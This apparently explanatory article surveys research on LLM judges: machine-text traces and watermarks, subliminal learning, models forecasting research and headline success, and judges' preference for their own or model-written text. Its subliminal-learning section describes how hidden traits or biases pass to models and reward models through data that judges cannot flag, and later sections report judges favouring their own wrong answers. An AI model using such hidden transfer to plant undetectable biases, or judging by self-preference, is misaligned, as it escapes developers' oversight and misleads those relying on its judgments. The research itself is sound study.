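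A judge can still respond to side effects of a watermark. *Look It Up* (2026) tests a watermark that carries a longer message. A judge compared marked and unmarked product reviews and social media posts for how believable they were as human writing, and it slightly favoured the marked texts. In its written reasons, it sometimes praised the marked texts for a more conversational tone and criticised the unmarked ones for sounding "corporate". Readers can notice tone too, so a preference for marked text is not evidence that a judge has detected the mark.

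### Traces that nobody planned

Even without a watermark, machine text carries statistical traces. Before drawing the next token, the software often discards unlikely candidates, for example by keeping only the 10 or 50 most probable. Human writers have no such cut-off. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garces Arias, Sapargali and colleagues (2026) calculated that a cut-off of 10 would have discarded about 18% of the tokens in human texts, and a cut-off of 50 about 8%. Technical terms, proper names and precise alternatives to generic expressions were especially likely to fall outside the cut-off.

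The researchers then tried to separate human from machine text with only two measurements. One was the average log-probability that a small reference model gave to the tokens, and the other was how rarely the text repeated short sequences of words. They analysed over 1.8 million texts from eight models. Simple classifiers using these measurements would rank a human text as more human than a machine text about 97% of the time. Human text had an average log-probability of −2.73, compared with about −1.67 for text from beam search, a method that looks for the most probable sequence. With natural logarithms, those figures correspond to a perplexity of about 15 for human text and 5 for beam search. (Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given model.)

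The trace is real, but the study is weak evidence that readers miss it, because it did not ask readers to identify the source. Some traces were obvious. One beam-search text repeated nearly the same sentence about an officer's command, changing only the dates and the battalion number. The experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study identified almost every article without calculating anything. The 97% may also not hold for current models, because most of the models tested were small or old by 2026 standards and the passages were at most 256 tokens long.

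The trace also revealed little about quality. For 300 texts that people rated for quality, the correlation between the rating and the estimated probability of machine authorship was 0.097, which was not statistically significant. People gave human-written texts the highest average rating, 3.26 out of 5, and beam-search texts the lowest, 2.0. But some settings produced erratic, incoherent text, and the classifier gave such text a lower probability of being machine-written. An unusual choice of words can be a precise term or nonsense, and the two measurements cannot distinguish between these cases.

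### Traits absorbed from lists of numbers

Training can pass a trait from one model to another through data that appear unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats. When the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

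The effect can be very large. In a replication in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the original model chose the cat in 3.1% of responses. A student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher chose it in 2.9%, and one trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured cats chose it in 91.1%. The control with the ordinary teacher rules out the possibility that training on numbers alone makes a model favour cats.

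The size of the effect depends on how the student trains. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. After training on 25,800 lists, their students named the cat 87% of the time with the smallest add-on and 3% of the time when training could change every weight. But students trained on all their weights also acquired the preference when given far more lists. Penalties that kept a student close to its starting point also strengthened the transfer, although such penalties usually limit unintended changes.

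The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues thought transfer through numbers required a shared base model, but Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different ones. One of the explanations they review is that a model's weights link unrelated tokens, so that making "cat" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. A student with the same weights would have the same links, so training it on those numbers would make "cat" more likely too, whereas a different model would link the numbers to something else.

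Another explanation is that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, and training on the numbers reproduces this shift in the student. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) supports this idea. Its researchers added such a direction to the teacher directly, and it partly reappeared in the same layers of the student. The question is still open. The publisher's site, Nature Asia, reports that Cloud and colleagues call the mechanism unclear and acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simple traits.

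According to Feng and colleagues, human readers and LLM judges find little or no trace of the trait in data of this kind. Training on such lists can therefore give a model a preference for cats even when a judge that reads the same lists finds nothing about cats in them.

This gap between what models learn from text and what readers notice in it is less certain when the data consist of ordinary prose. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model that favors, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions. An LLM judge, told which preference to look for, removes every answer in which it finds even a subtle sign of it, yet student models trained on the rest still acquire the preference. Later investigations, which Feng and colleagues review, found that the remaining answers contained subtle traces of the preference, and that people and LLM judges could often identify it by reading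 them. This variant is therefore a poor example of information that people cannot perceive.

A hidden trait can also enter through the choice of examples, without a teacher writing any text. Logit-linear selection starts from an existing collection of prompts, each with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. For a prompt p and an instruction s, such as one to love owls, it calculates

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

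where π is the probability that the teacher gives to an answer. A high w means that the instruction makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Researchers keep the pairs with the highest w and train a student to favour the preferred answers. The student can acquire the bias in the instruction, although it never sees the instruction.

This result matters for LLM judges because reward models learn from pairs like these. A biased selection of pairs might give a reward model a consistent preference that is unrelated to quality and that nobody could find by inspecting individual pairs.

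### What a model can use when it judges

An LLM judge perceives a difference between two texts only if it extracts information about that difference from the texts themselves. A statistic that a separate detector calculates can't affect the judge's choice unless the judge's own processing also captures it. Information absorbed in training can affect the choice, but as a bias that the judge brings to the texts. For example, a student model that learned to love cats from a teacher model's lists of numbers might favour stories about cats, even stories with no hidden pattern. That preference would not show that the student can recognise which lists came from a cat-loving teacher.

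Models can extract some information that readers don't see. One kind of watermark hides a message in special Unicode characters, some of which are invisible on screen or look like ordinary letters. A model receives the underlying character codes, so it has access to differences that don't show on the page. *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (2025) tested ten such methods on six models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished the marked text from the original in every case. Some models recovered the hidden message when given the watermarking program's source code, but none did without it.

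In this test, the models had to find a mark, not decide which text was better. A judge might detect the hidden characters and ignore them, or favour the clean version without mentioning them. Readers would also see the difference if a text editor displayed the hidden characters, so here they lack access to the characters rather than the ability to understand them.

Predictability is more likely to influence ordinary judging. LLMs work by predicting the next token, so an LLM judge has information about how predictable a text's words are. This doesn't establish that the information affects its verdict, or that predictable words are better.

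Each of these experiments has a record of the right answer, such as the key, the teacher's instruction, the author or the original characters, but none of these records shows which text is better. A judge that consistently preferred answers marked by SynthID-Text would be responding to something other than quality, since the mark doesn't make answers better on average. Testing for differences in quality requires a different kind of record, such as whether the texts chosen by a training-data filter produced a better model.

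In a parallel case from medical imaging, researchers trained neural networks to predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors cannot reliably do by looking. Sex is a fact in patients' records, so the researchers could use it both to label the training photographs and to check the predictions. An LLM judge has usually had no comparable training on which texts are better by a standard that readers can't perceive, so if it detects hidden quality, it must have learned to do so from something else.

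## Do models predict from text what will succeed better than experts do?

Some language models have now had training like that of the retina networks. Researchers showed them thousands of pairs of texts, each labeled with the outcome, such as which of two research ideas worked. If such a model then picks the winners of new pairs more often than experts do, it is using something the experts missed or misjudged. This may be a feature of the text or the model's knowledge of the field, and most of the experiments can't separate the two.

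### Which research idea will work?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can tell which of two AI research ideas will work better before anyone tries them. The ideas in each pair are methods with the same goal, such as getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The correct answer is the method that did better on most of a set of benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores).

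The researchers took methods and results from papers at major AI conferences. A language model summarised each method in a standard format and left out the results. The researchers paired only methods that the same paper had compared, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Students then checked the 1,585 test pairs against the original papers in four rounds. The share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the last.

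The system was GPT-4.1, fine-tuned (trained further) on 6,000 earlier pairs whose winners were known. It could also search for and summarise papers from before June 2024. GPT-4.1's training data also end in June 2024, and every test pair included at least one idea published later, so the model should not have had access to the results. The system picked the winning idea in 77.0% of the test pairs, a d′ of about 1.0.

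The researchers compared the system with people on 45 of the test pairs, which covered five topics in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Five experts, most of whom had published on the topic, judged the pairs on each topic and spent about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the system was right on 64.4%. If only the most accurate expert on each topic is counted, the experts were right on 60.0%.

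### How much do 45 pairs show?

The system was right on 29 of the 45 pairs and the experts' majority vote on 22, a difference of seven pairs. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy on pairs like these is about 50% to 77% for the system and about 35% to 63% for the experts. If we treat the two scores as coming from separate samples, the gap of 15.6 points has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 36-point lead for the system to a 5-point lead for the experts.

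However, the system and the experts judged the same pairs, so a better analysis counts only the pairs on which one was right and the other wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the system alone would be right on about 15 pairs and the experts alone on about 8. By chance, 23 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 21% of the time. With the same seven-pair lead, that probability would fall below 5% only if the system and the experts had disagreed on nine pairs or fewer. The result favours the system but doesn't establish that it is better.

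The 60.0% for the best experts is an unreliable measure of what a good expert can do. The researchers picked these experts by their scores on the same 45 pairs, so luck helped decide who counted as best. If five people each guessed on nine pairs, the top scorer would get about 69% right on average. The 60.0% therefore isn't evidence that any of the experts could do the task.

Wen and colleagues also report that individual experts agreed with the majority vote 75.1% of the time, which they liken to the agreement between reviewers at a conference. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. The experts therefore agreed only slightly more often than chance would produce. The experts relied on their general research experience, while the system had learned from 6,000 solved pairs. Feedback helped the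 Czech readers, and practice might have helped these experts too.

The scoring rule favoured the experts. The researchers gave the system each pair in both orders and counted the pair as wrong if the two answers conflicted. In an ordinary forced choice, the system would get about half of the conflicting pairs right, so its accuracy would be at least 64.4%.

### Shortcuts and unpublished ideas

Papers usually report that their new method beats older ones, so a model could score well by always choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues divided the test pairs by whether the newer or the older idea had won, and the system was about equally accurate on both groups. It slightly favoured longer descriptions. When they added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, the system's accuracy barely changed.

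The researchers also had a language model look for differences between the ideas the system chose and those it rejected. This produced 289 usable candidate features, such as a preference for more mathematical methods. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when a feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. A system that relied on one such feature alone would have been wrong every time that feature pointed to the loser.

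These tests consider one feature at a time, so a combination of weak cues could still explain part of the accuracy, as the researchers acknowledge. Some of the cues may also be valid. For example, if specialised methods do work better on the benchmarks in their own papers, a good researcher would take that into account too.

A harder problem is that the labels come from published papers. Authors have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, and failed ideas are rarely published. A model could therefore predict the labels well partly by learning which kinds of methods authors present as better.

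A small test on unpublished ideas avoids some of this problem. It used 35 new ideas for prompting language models, about half from an AI system and half from NLP experts. Researchers had implemented every idea, spending an average of 103 hours on each, so the failures were recorded too. The test compared each idea with its baseline, the existing method it was supposed to improve on, which gave 33 pairs without ties. The system being tested was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and no experts judged these pairs.

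### What models know without the training

Most LLM judges have not been trained on outcomes, so the success of a model trained on outcomes is little evidence that their preferences are accurate. Wen and colleagues conclude that models without such training do no better than guessing on this task. With the same access to earlier papers, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% before fine-tuning and 77.0% after it. If it was guessing before fine-tuning, its preference for one research proposal over another was not evidence of which would work.

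But 51.9% doesn't show that the model was guessing, because conflicting answers counted as wrong. A model that answers at random will be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, and a model that always picks the first text will score zero. If GPT-4.1 gave conflicting answers on 30% of the pairs, for example, it was right on 74% of the rest, where guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning may therefore have raised the score partly by making the model more consistent, and not only by teaching it which ideas work.

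*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses the same rule and correctly gives the score for random guessing as 25%. Its 11,488 pairs come from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored between 20% and 25% before fine-tuning and 77.1% after. GPT-5, a far larger model with no training on the task, scored 61.1%. The rule can only lower a score, so GPT-5 would be right at least 61.1% of the time in a forced choice. A model with no training on the task can therefore do clearly better than guessing.

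Part of that success could come from memory. The test ideas date from the same years as the training ideas, and the leaderboards were already public, so the models may have read some of the results. To reduce this risk, Mule and colleagues added pairs from 2024 or later in other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties. On these pairs, the best small model scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Both figures are well above 25%, but neither is enough to conclude that the model would be right more than half the time in a forced choice.

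On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, one of Mule and colleagues' small models scored 67.5% without further training. Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned system scored 77.0%, which is a more relevant comparison than the one Mule and colleagues make, with Wen and colleagues' 51.4% for GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning. On the easiest pairs, the small models also had a clear bias towards newer ideas. One model's explanations often cited an idea's recency, although the descriptions contained no dates. Mule and colleagues report no expert scores, so their study shows that training on outcomes works with a small model, but not that the model outperforms people.

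### Citations as the answer key

Experiments are expensive, so some researchers use citations as the outcome to predict. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 720,341 pairs of papers. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. Models read only the titles, abstracts and dates, and learned to predict which paper had more citations.

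The best trained model was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, again counting conflicting answers as wrong, compared with 69.7% for the same model before training. On papers from 2025, after the training period, it scored 83.1%. It was also right 88.5% of the time when predicting which of two conference submissions had received higher review scores. The gains from training remained when both papers in a pair came from the same senior academic or covered very similar topics, so the academic's reputation and the topic's popularity can't explain all of them.

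GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without any training on the task. With 1,000 pairs, that is too close to the trained model's 82.7% to show which is better. Training on outcomes therefore gave almost no advantage over a stronger untrained model. No human experts took the test, so it doesn't show whether either model predicts citations better than a researcher in the field.

Citations are a weaker standard than experimental results because they depend on what other researchers notice and find useful. A paper with an ordinary idea can collect many citations if its subject is popular, and a good paper can go unnoticed for years. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't remove all such biases.

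Citations also can't reveal quality that people are collectively unable to perceive, because people decide what to cite. Tong and colleagues appeal to Hume's idea that good taste is the joint verdict of qualified judges, and in their test a model succeeds by predicting that verdict. If the whole research community overlooked a good paper, a model that chose it would be marked wrong.

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted individual researchers' choices instead. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 25 pairs of research proposals. A system learned their preferences from the first 15 pairs and was tested on the other 10. It scored 0.693 on a measure that gives more weight to choices the researcher felt sure about. A model simply given the first 15 choices in its prompt scored 0.479.

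Learning individual taste added only 0.013 to that score, or about one of the 70 test comparisons. The system starts from a general model of which proposals are better, based on the verdicts of several LLM judges, and this model alone scored 0.680. Two of the researchers also made opposite choices on the same pairs, so correctly predicting one researcher's preference doesn't show which proposal is better. Fan and colleagues measure success against people's preferences, so their test would penalize a system for detecting a merit that the researcher had missed.

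### Neuroscience results

Models outperform experts most clearly on a test called BrainBench. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each one, a specialist wrote a second version with a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The background and methods stayed the same, and the new version still had to make sense. Models and experts had to pick the abstract with the real result.

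Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, and 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from experts whose self-rated expertise on the item was in the top fifth raised the experts' accuracy to 66.2%. The overall averages correspond to a d′ of 1.26 for the models and 0.48 for the experts. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, since the experts made 1,011 judgments and every model outscored them.

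The experts did better than guessing, so they could perceive some of the difference. A group of them might match the models. If 11 experts were each right 63.4% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 82% of the time. Real experts share some of their errors, so a majority vote might never reach 82%.

Models and experts tended to find different cases hard. The correlation between human and model difficulty was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between models. This suggests that each group uses information that the other misses. Luo and colleagues report that combining human and machine judgments on BrainBench gave better results than either alone. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* studied such combinations on 100 further cases written by GPT-4. It used these cases because the gap between models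 and experts was smaller on them, although the models were still clearly ahead.

The researchers calculated the perplexity of each version of the abstract, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the model, and counted the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice. They did not ask the model which version was right. Models did worse after developers tuned them for conversation. The knowledge is therefore present in the model's probabilities, but an LLM judge that answers in words may make less use of it.

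### Did the models remember the abstracts?

A model that had read the real abstract during training would assign it a higher probability, and could choose it without predicting the study's results. Luo and colleagues first looked for memorised text by comparing each text's perplexity with how much zlib, a file-compression program, could shrink it. Text that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

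This check can't reliably distinguish articles that were in a model's training data from articles that weren't. For some of the models, the researchers knew exactly which scientific articles were in the training data, and the ratios for those articles largely overlapped with the ratios for articles that weren't. An abstract that appeared once in the training data might therefore have helped a model without leaving any sign of memorisation.

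Two other checks are more convincing. If early versions of the papers had leaked into the training data, the models should have done better on abstracts from January 2023 than on those from October, but they did not. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience papers, leaving out early drafts and every BrainBench abstract, and it still outperformed the experts.

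An abstract's description of the background could still leak the result, because authors write it after they know what they found. When the models saw only the sentence with the altered result, they did much worse, which shows that they used the rest of the abstract. They may have used knowledge of neuroscience, hints in the background, or both. The experts read the same text, so if there were hints, the models picked up on them better than the experts did.

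### Which headline will people click?

Headline tests come closer to measuring the quality of writing. Between 2013 and 2015, the news site Upworthy randomly assigned visitors to see different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) selected 2,892 test pairs in which the article, picture and opening paragraph were the same but the click rates clearly differed. The difference in clicks must therefore come from the headline or from chance.

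Qwen3-8B chose the more successful headline 53.7% of the time when asked which one it would click. Its accuracy rose to 86.5% after training on click records from earlier tests. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 72.1% without such training. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs, also trained on earlier results, reached 69.4%. Much of the information that predicts a headline's success is therefore in its vocabulary.

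The untrained models misjudged how some features of a headline affect clicks. Headlines with a question mark usually got fewer clicks than those without, but Qwen3-8B tended to choose the ones with a question mark. Opus 5.5 tended slightly to choose the ones without, but this tendency was less than half as strong as readers'. For example, both untrained models chose a question about why nobody was calling Batman crazy over a plain statement about a superhero's mental illness. The question drew clicks from 0.27% of the people who saw it, and the statement drew 1.20%.

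The archive is public, so the researchers checked whether the small model had memorized it. Given the first half of each of 600 headlines, the model completed only one exactly, and it completed winning headlines no better than losing ones. The researchers did not run this check on Opus 5.5.

Asking a model to imagine different readers does not seem to help. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) tested this on Upworthy headlines, and Jung and An report that a panel of ten imagined readers ranked them worse than a single prompt about a generic reader did. The study is exploratory because its data included results the researcher had already examined.

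Clicks don't measure quality, because a misleading headline can attract more of them than an honest one, and readers may regret clicking. The headline tests also can't reveal differences that no reader responds to, because they rely on readers' clicks. They can show that a model predicts readers' behaviour better than people can, but only if people make forecasts for the same pairs. Jung and An did not ask anyone to do this.

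### How well do people forecast such tests?

*LOLA* (2024) describes a survey in which people tried to pick the catchier of two Upworthy headlines whose click rates differed significantly, and presents it as evidence that the better headline is not obvious. According to the paper, editors tested only the versions they thought most promising. People were therefore choosing between two headlines that an expert had already selected, which is harder than telling good headlines from bad ones.

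*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) compares how well people and models predict the results of web page tests, in which half of the visitors see one version and half see another. The researchers asked professionals who design pages to increase sales or sign-ups to predict the results of 50 such tests. Even when these professionals were highly confident, they were right 49.3% of the time. The paper also cites an earlier survey that asked more than 200 practitioners about eight real tests and offered a prize for getting six right. Nobody won, and the average score was 2.3. The paper describes this as chance, which would be about right if each question had three possible answers.

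An LLM judge that answered only when it was confident gave answers on about half of the cases, and those answers agreed with the real outcomes with a kappa of 0.31. If each version won equally often, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 66%. The confidence interval for kappa, 0.025 to 0.555, corresponds to accuracies between 51% and 78%, so the judge may have been only slightly better than guessing.

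When the judge could not abstain, its confidence did not correspond to the outcomes. The professionals and the models tended to agree about which version should win, but both were right only about half the time. Agreement between people and models therefore does not guarantee that either has recognised what works.

### Text that makes better models

Another outcome label is how useful a text is for training a language model. Developers choose training data with filters, which are programs that score web pages and keep the highest-scoring ones. *DataComp-LM* (2024) tested whether filters that agree with people about quality also produce better models. Three people rated 499 documents, and the researchers measured how well each filter separated the documents rated good from those rated bad. They found no correlation between this measure and the overall accuracy of models trained on the pages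 each filter selected.

People's ratings of a document thus seem to be a poor guide to how much a model learns from it. But cleaning had already removed obvious rubbish from the documents, and a correlation is harder to find when the remaining differences are small. The comparison also includes only a limited number of filters. And it doesn't show that an LLM judge would recognise useful training text better than people do, since the filters succeeded at selecting documents, not at predicting which ones would help.

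A later study found that text can look better to both LLM judges and people without being more useful for a particular purpose. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) had four LLM judges and six human experts rank four collections of text derived from speech. Both groups ranked them in the same order, but the higher-ranked collections did not help a system find the right passages more accurately.

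### Writing or ideas?

The comparisons differ in what varies between the texts and in how well models predict success without training on outcomes. An asterisk marks scores that count conflicting answers as wrong.

| Study | What varies | What decides | Best untrained score | Best trained score | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, all test pairs | Research ideas | Benchmark results | About 52%* | 77.0%* | Not tested |
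| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs | Research ideas | Benchmark results | Not reported | 64.4%* | 48.9% |
| Mule and colleagues | Research ideas | Benchmark results | 61.1%* | 77.1%* | Not tested |
| Tong and colleagues | Whole abstracts | Citations | 81.6%* | 82.7%* | Not tested |
| Luo and colleagues | Reported results | The real result | 81.4% (average) | About 3 points higher for one model | 63.4% |
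| Jung and An | Headline wording | Clicks | 72.1% | 87.4% | Not tested |

The two studies with expert scores both concern ideas or facts. Wen and colleagues replaced the original prose with summaries in a standard format, so their system had to judge the methods themselves. In BrainBench, the two abstracts have almost the same wording but report different results. Success at either task may mean that a model knows more about the field than the experts do, but it doesn't show that the model is better at recognising good writing.

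Citgation counts reflect both the writing and the idea, because a clear abstract and a good idea can both attract readers. Only the headline tests isolate wording, and they measure success by clicks. They show that a small model can learn to predict the effects of wording from thousands of recorded outcomes, but can barely do so when prompted without that training.

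## When models prefer model-written text, do they respond to quality or to familiarity?

When LLM judges compare a text written by a person with one written by a language model, they tend to choose the model's. The model's text may be better, or the judge may favour familiar wording or react to a label that names the author. These explanations can overlap, because a familiar text can also be a good one. Much of the research concerns self-preference, a judge's preference for its own output, which is narrower than a preference for model-written text in general.

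### Products, papers and films

In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Laurito and colleagues tested the broader tendency, which they call AI–AI bias. They collected 109 product descriptions from an online shop, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote competing versions. The models then read the human and model-written versions of each text, in both orders, and chose which product, paper or film to recommend, although both versions described the same one.

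The models had different information for each kind of text. For a product, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of features, and a model wrote a new description from that list. For a paper, the model wrote the abstract from the rest of the paper. It was told to keep roughly to the original length, because its abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long. For a film, the model had only the title and the year, so it had to describe the plot from memory.

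Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of text, faced the same choices as the models without knowing who had written what. When GPT-4 had written the model's version, the assistants chose it in 36% of cases for products, compared with 89% for the models. The figures were 61% and 78% for papers, and 58% and 70% for films.

The researchers count the difference between the two rates as bias, which gives 53 percentage points for products, 17 for papers and 12 for films. This relies on the human-ceiling assumption that people's preferences reflect every real signal of quality.

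### Can people's choices set the limit?

If people and models judge quality by the same criterion and the model's text is better, both should tend to prefer it. Subtracting one group's rate of choosing the model's text from the other's also assumes that people apply the criterion as reliably as models do. If people apply it less reliably, they will choose the model's text less often, even with the same criterion.

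Suppose that a reader applies the models' criterion in a share r of the pairs and guesses in the rest. If the models choose the model-written text at rate m, the reader chooses it at rate

r × m + (1 − r) × 50%

The table uses an r of 40%, which fits people's choices on GPT-4's abstracts.

| Texts | Models' rate | Noisy reader with the same criterion | People's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 61% |
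| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 66% | 36% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 54% | 49% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 52% | 57% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 56% | 29% |

The same r fits both the abstracts and GPT-4's film summaries, so the gaps for papers and films could arise even if people and models valued the same things. That doesn't prove that noise caused the gaps, since the assistants may also have disliked something that the models liked.

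For products, the people leaned towards the human-written descriptions, while the models leaned strongly towards the model-written ones. Noise can pull a rate towards 50% but not past it, so it can't explain this result. The two groups must have used different criteria, at least for products.

Six people is a small sample, however. If the assistants' individual rates varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, their average would have a margin of error of about 16 points. The 36% for GPT-4's products would then be compatible with no preference, but the 29% for GPT-3.5's would not. If the totals include answers of "no preference", GPT-4's products could also have won at least half of the remaining answers, but only if at least 28% of all answers were "no preference".

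The models' choices were noisy too. GPT-4 chose whichever film came first about 73% of the time, which pulls its measured preference towards 50%. The difference between two noisy rates can therefore be smaller or larger than the difference between the underlying preferences.

In Luo and colleagues' neuroscience test, where the right answers were known, the models were 18 points more accurate than the experts. Subtracting the experts' rate in the same way would count those 18 points as bias, so the human-ceiling assumption is false as a general rule.

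### The exchange with Yu and colleagues

Yu and colleagues responded in a letter to the same journal. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) first defend the human texts. They point out that online shops often hire professionals to write product descriptions, that academics put substantial effort into their abstracts, and that other sites often reuse Wikipedia's summaries, although volunteers write them. The models' texts were therefore compared with realistic human writing, but that doesn't establish which text in any pair was better.

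In the reply, Kulveit and colleagues also explain that they included human judges because models might write in ways that people find effective. They consider the difference between the models' choices and people's to be misalignment only if we take "the opinions of the research assistants to be the ground truth". They agree that the test should be repeated with larger and more diverse groups, and add that the word "effective" has no clear basis if communication need not work for people.

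The researchers suggest that the judges may react to regularities of style without necessarily detecting that a model wrote the text. A good impression of the prose may then lead them to view the product more favorably, which is known as a halo effect. The researchers consider this preference a fault whether or not the judges recognize model-written text, because prose style is poor evidence of a product's quality.

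That argument is strong for judgments about the item. Both texts describe the same product, so a judge that cared only about the product would have no reason to favour either. But by that standard people also erred, though less than the models did. The argument also doesn't show which text was better written, because the judges were asked to recommend an item. The models wrote the film summaries from memory, so the two versions may also have told different parts of the plot.

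### When one answer is right

When a task has a known answer, quality can be judged without relying on anyone's taste. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice factual questions and short programming tasks. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

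When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. On the mathematics problems, this was true 96.6% of the time for Qwen2.5-72B and 95.2% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On the other two tasks, the figures for these models were between 81% and 89%. The researchers conclude that most self-preference in strong models is legitimate, by which they mean that the preferred answer is correct.

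These percentages are weak evidence of whether a judge can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose a model's own answer is correct in 95 of 100 such pairs. If it always chose its own answer without reading either, 95% of its choices would count as correct self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues also report that models that solve more tasks judge more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. Judges that always chose their own answers would produce such a correlation too, because stronger models more often have the right answer.

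A better test looks at cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time on the mathematics problems and 73% of the time on the factual questions. Being right could therefore have raised the mathematics rate by at most 14 points. The model gave these verdicts without writing out any reasoning. Judges made fewer of these mistakes when they reasoned first, and models trained to reason at length made the fewest.

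### Other models as the answer key

Most writing has no answer that a program can check, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the combined verdict of three other models, called the gold judgment, as a stand-in for true quality. The paper's DBG score is the rate at which a judge prefers its own answers minus the rate at which the gold judgment prefers them. A score of zero means no self-preference.

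Subtracting the gold rate can reverse an apparent self-preference. In one comparison with a Llama model, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, while the Llama model chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so Qwen seems to favour itself. But Qwen's answers were better 54.5% of the time according to the gold judgments, which gives Qwen a DBG score of −2.2 points.

The gold judgment is only a rough measure of quality. On 100 pairs of answers, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. Both favoured the same model overall, so they would have agreed about 54% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.43. The three gold judges may also share preferences with the judge under test. If all models prefer a certain style, the subtraction removes that shared preference and leaves only the preferences specific to the judge under test.

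Smaller models had much higher scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Noise could explain a difference like this. If the small model's answers won only 8.3% of the gold judgments, a judge choosing by coin toss would pick them 50% of the time and also score 41.7, the difference between the two rates. Noise in a poor judge's choices can therefore look like a preference for its own writing, just as noise in people's choices can make the models look biased in Laurito and colleagues' comparison.

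### Separating self-preference from mistakes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for such mistakes. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and recorded the probability that the judge would choose it over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally wrong or inferior answer from another model and measured the probability again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

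Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers to mathematics problems an average probability of 54.1%, compared with 34.1% for other models' wrong answers, which leaves 20.0 points of self-preference. The small model Llama-3.2-3B slightly favoured other models' wrong answers, giving them 35.7% and its own 30.6%. Strong models make few mistakes, so the Qwen figure is based on only 20 cases. The 86% that Chen, Wei and colleagues report for this model is less reliable for the same reason.

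Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The main text attributes the remaining 89.6% to difficulty in judging, and the results for individual models fit that explanation, although the abstract describes this share differently. In about half of the experiments, the evidence for self-preference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for the control.

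Some models showed effects well above the average. On factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points and Qwen2.5-72B by 19.3. Asking judges to reason first did not reliably reduce this preference, contrary to what Chen, Wei and colleagues found, and in some cases Qwen models favoured their own answers more after reasoning.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

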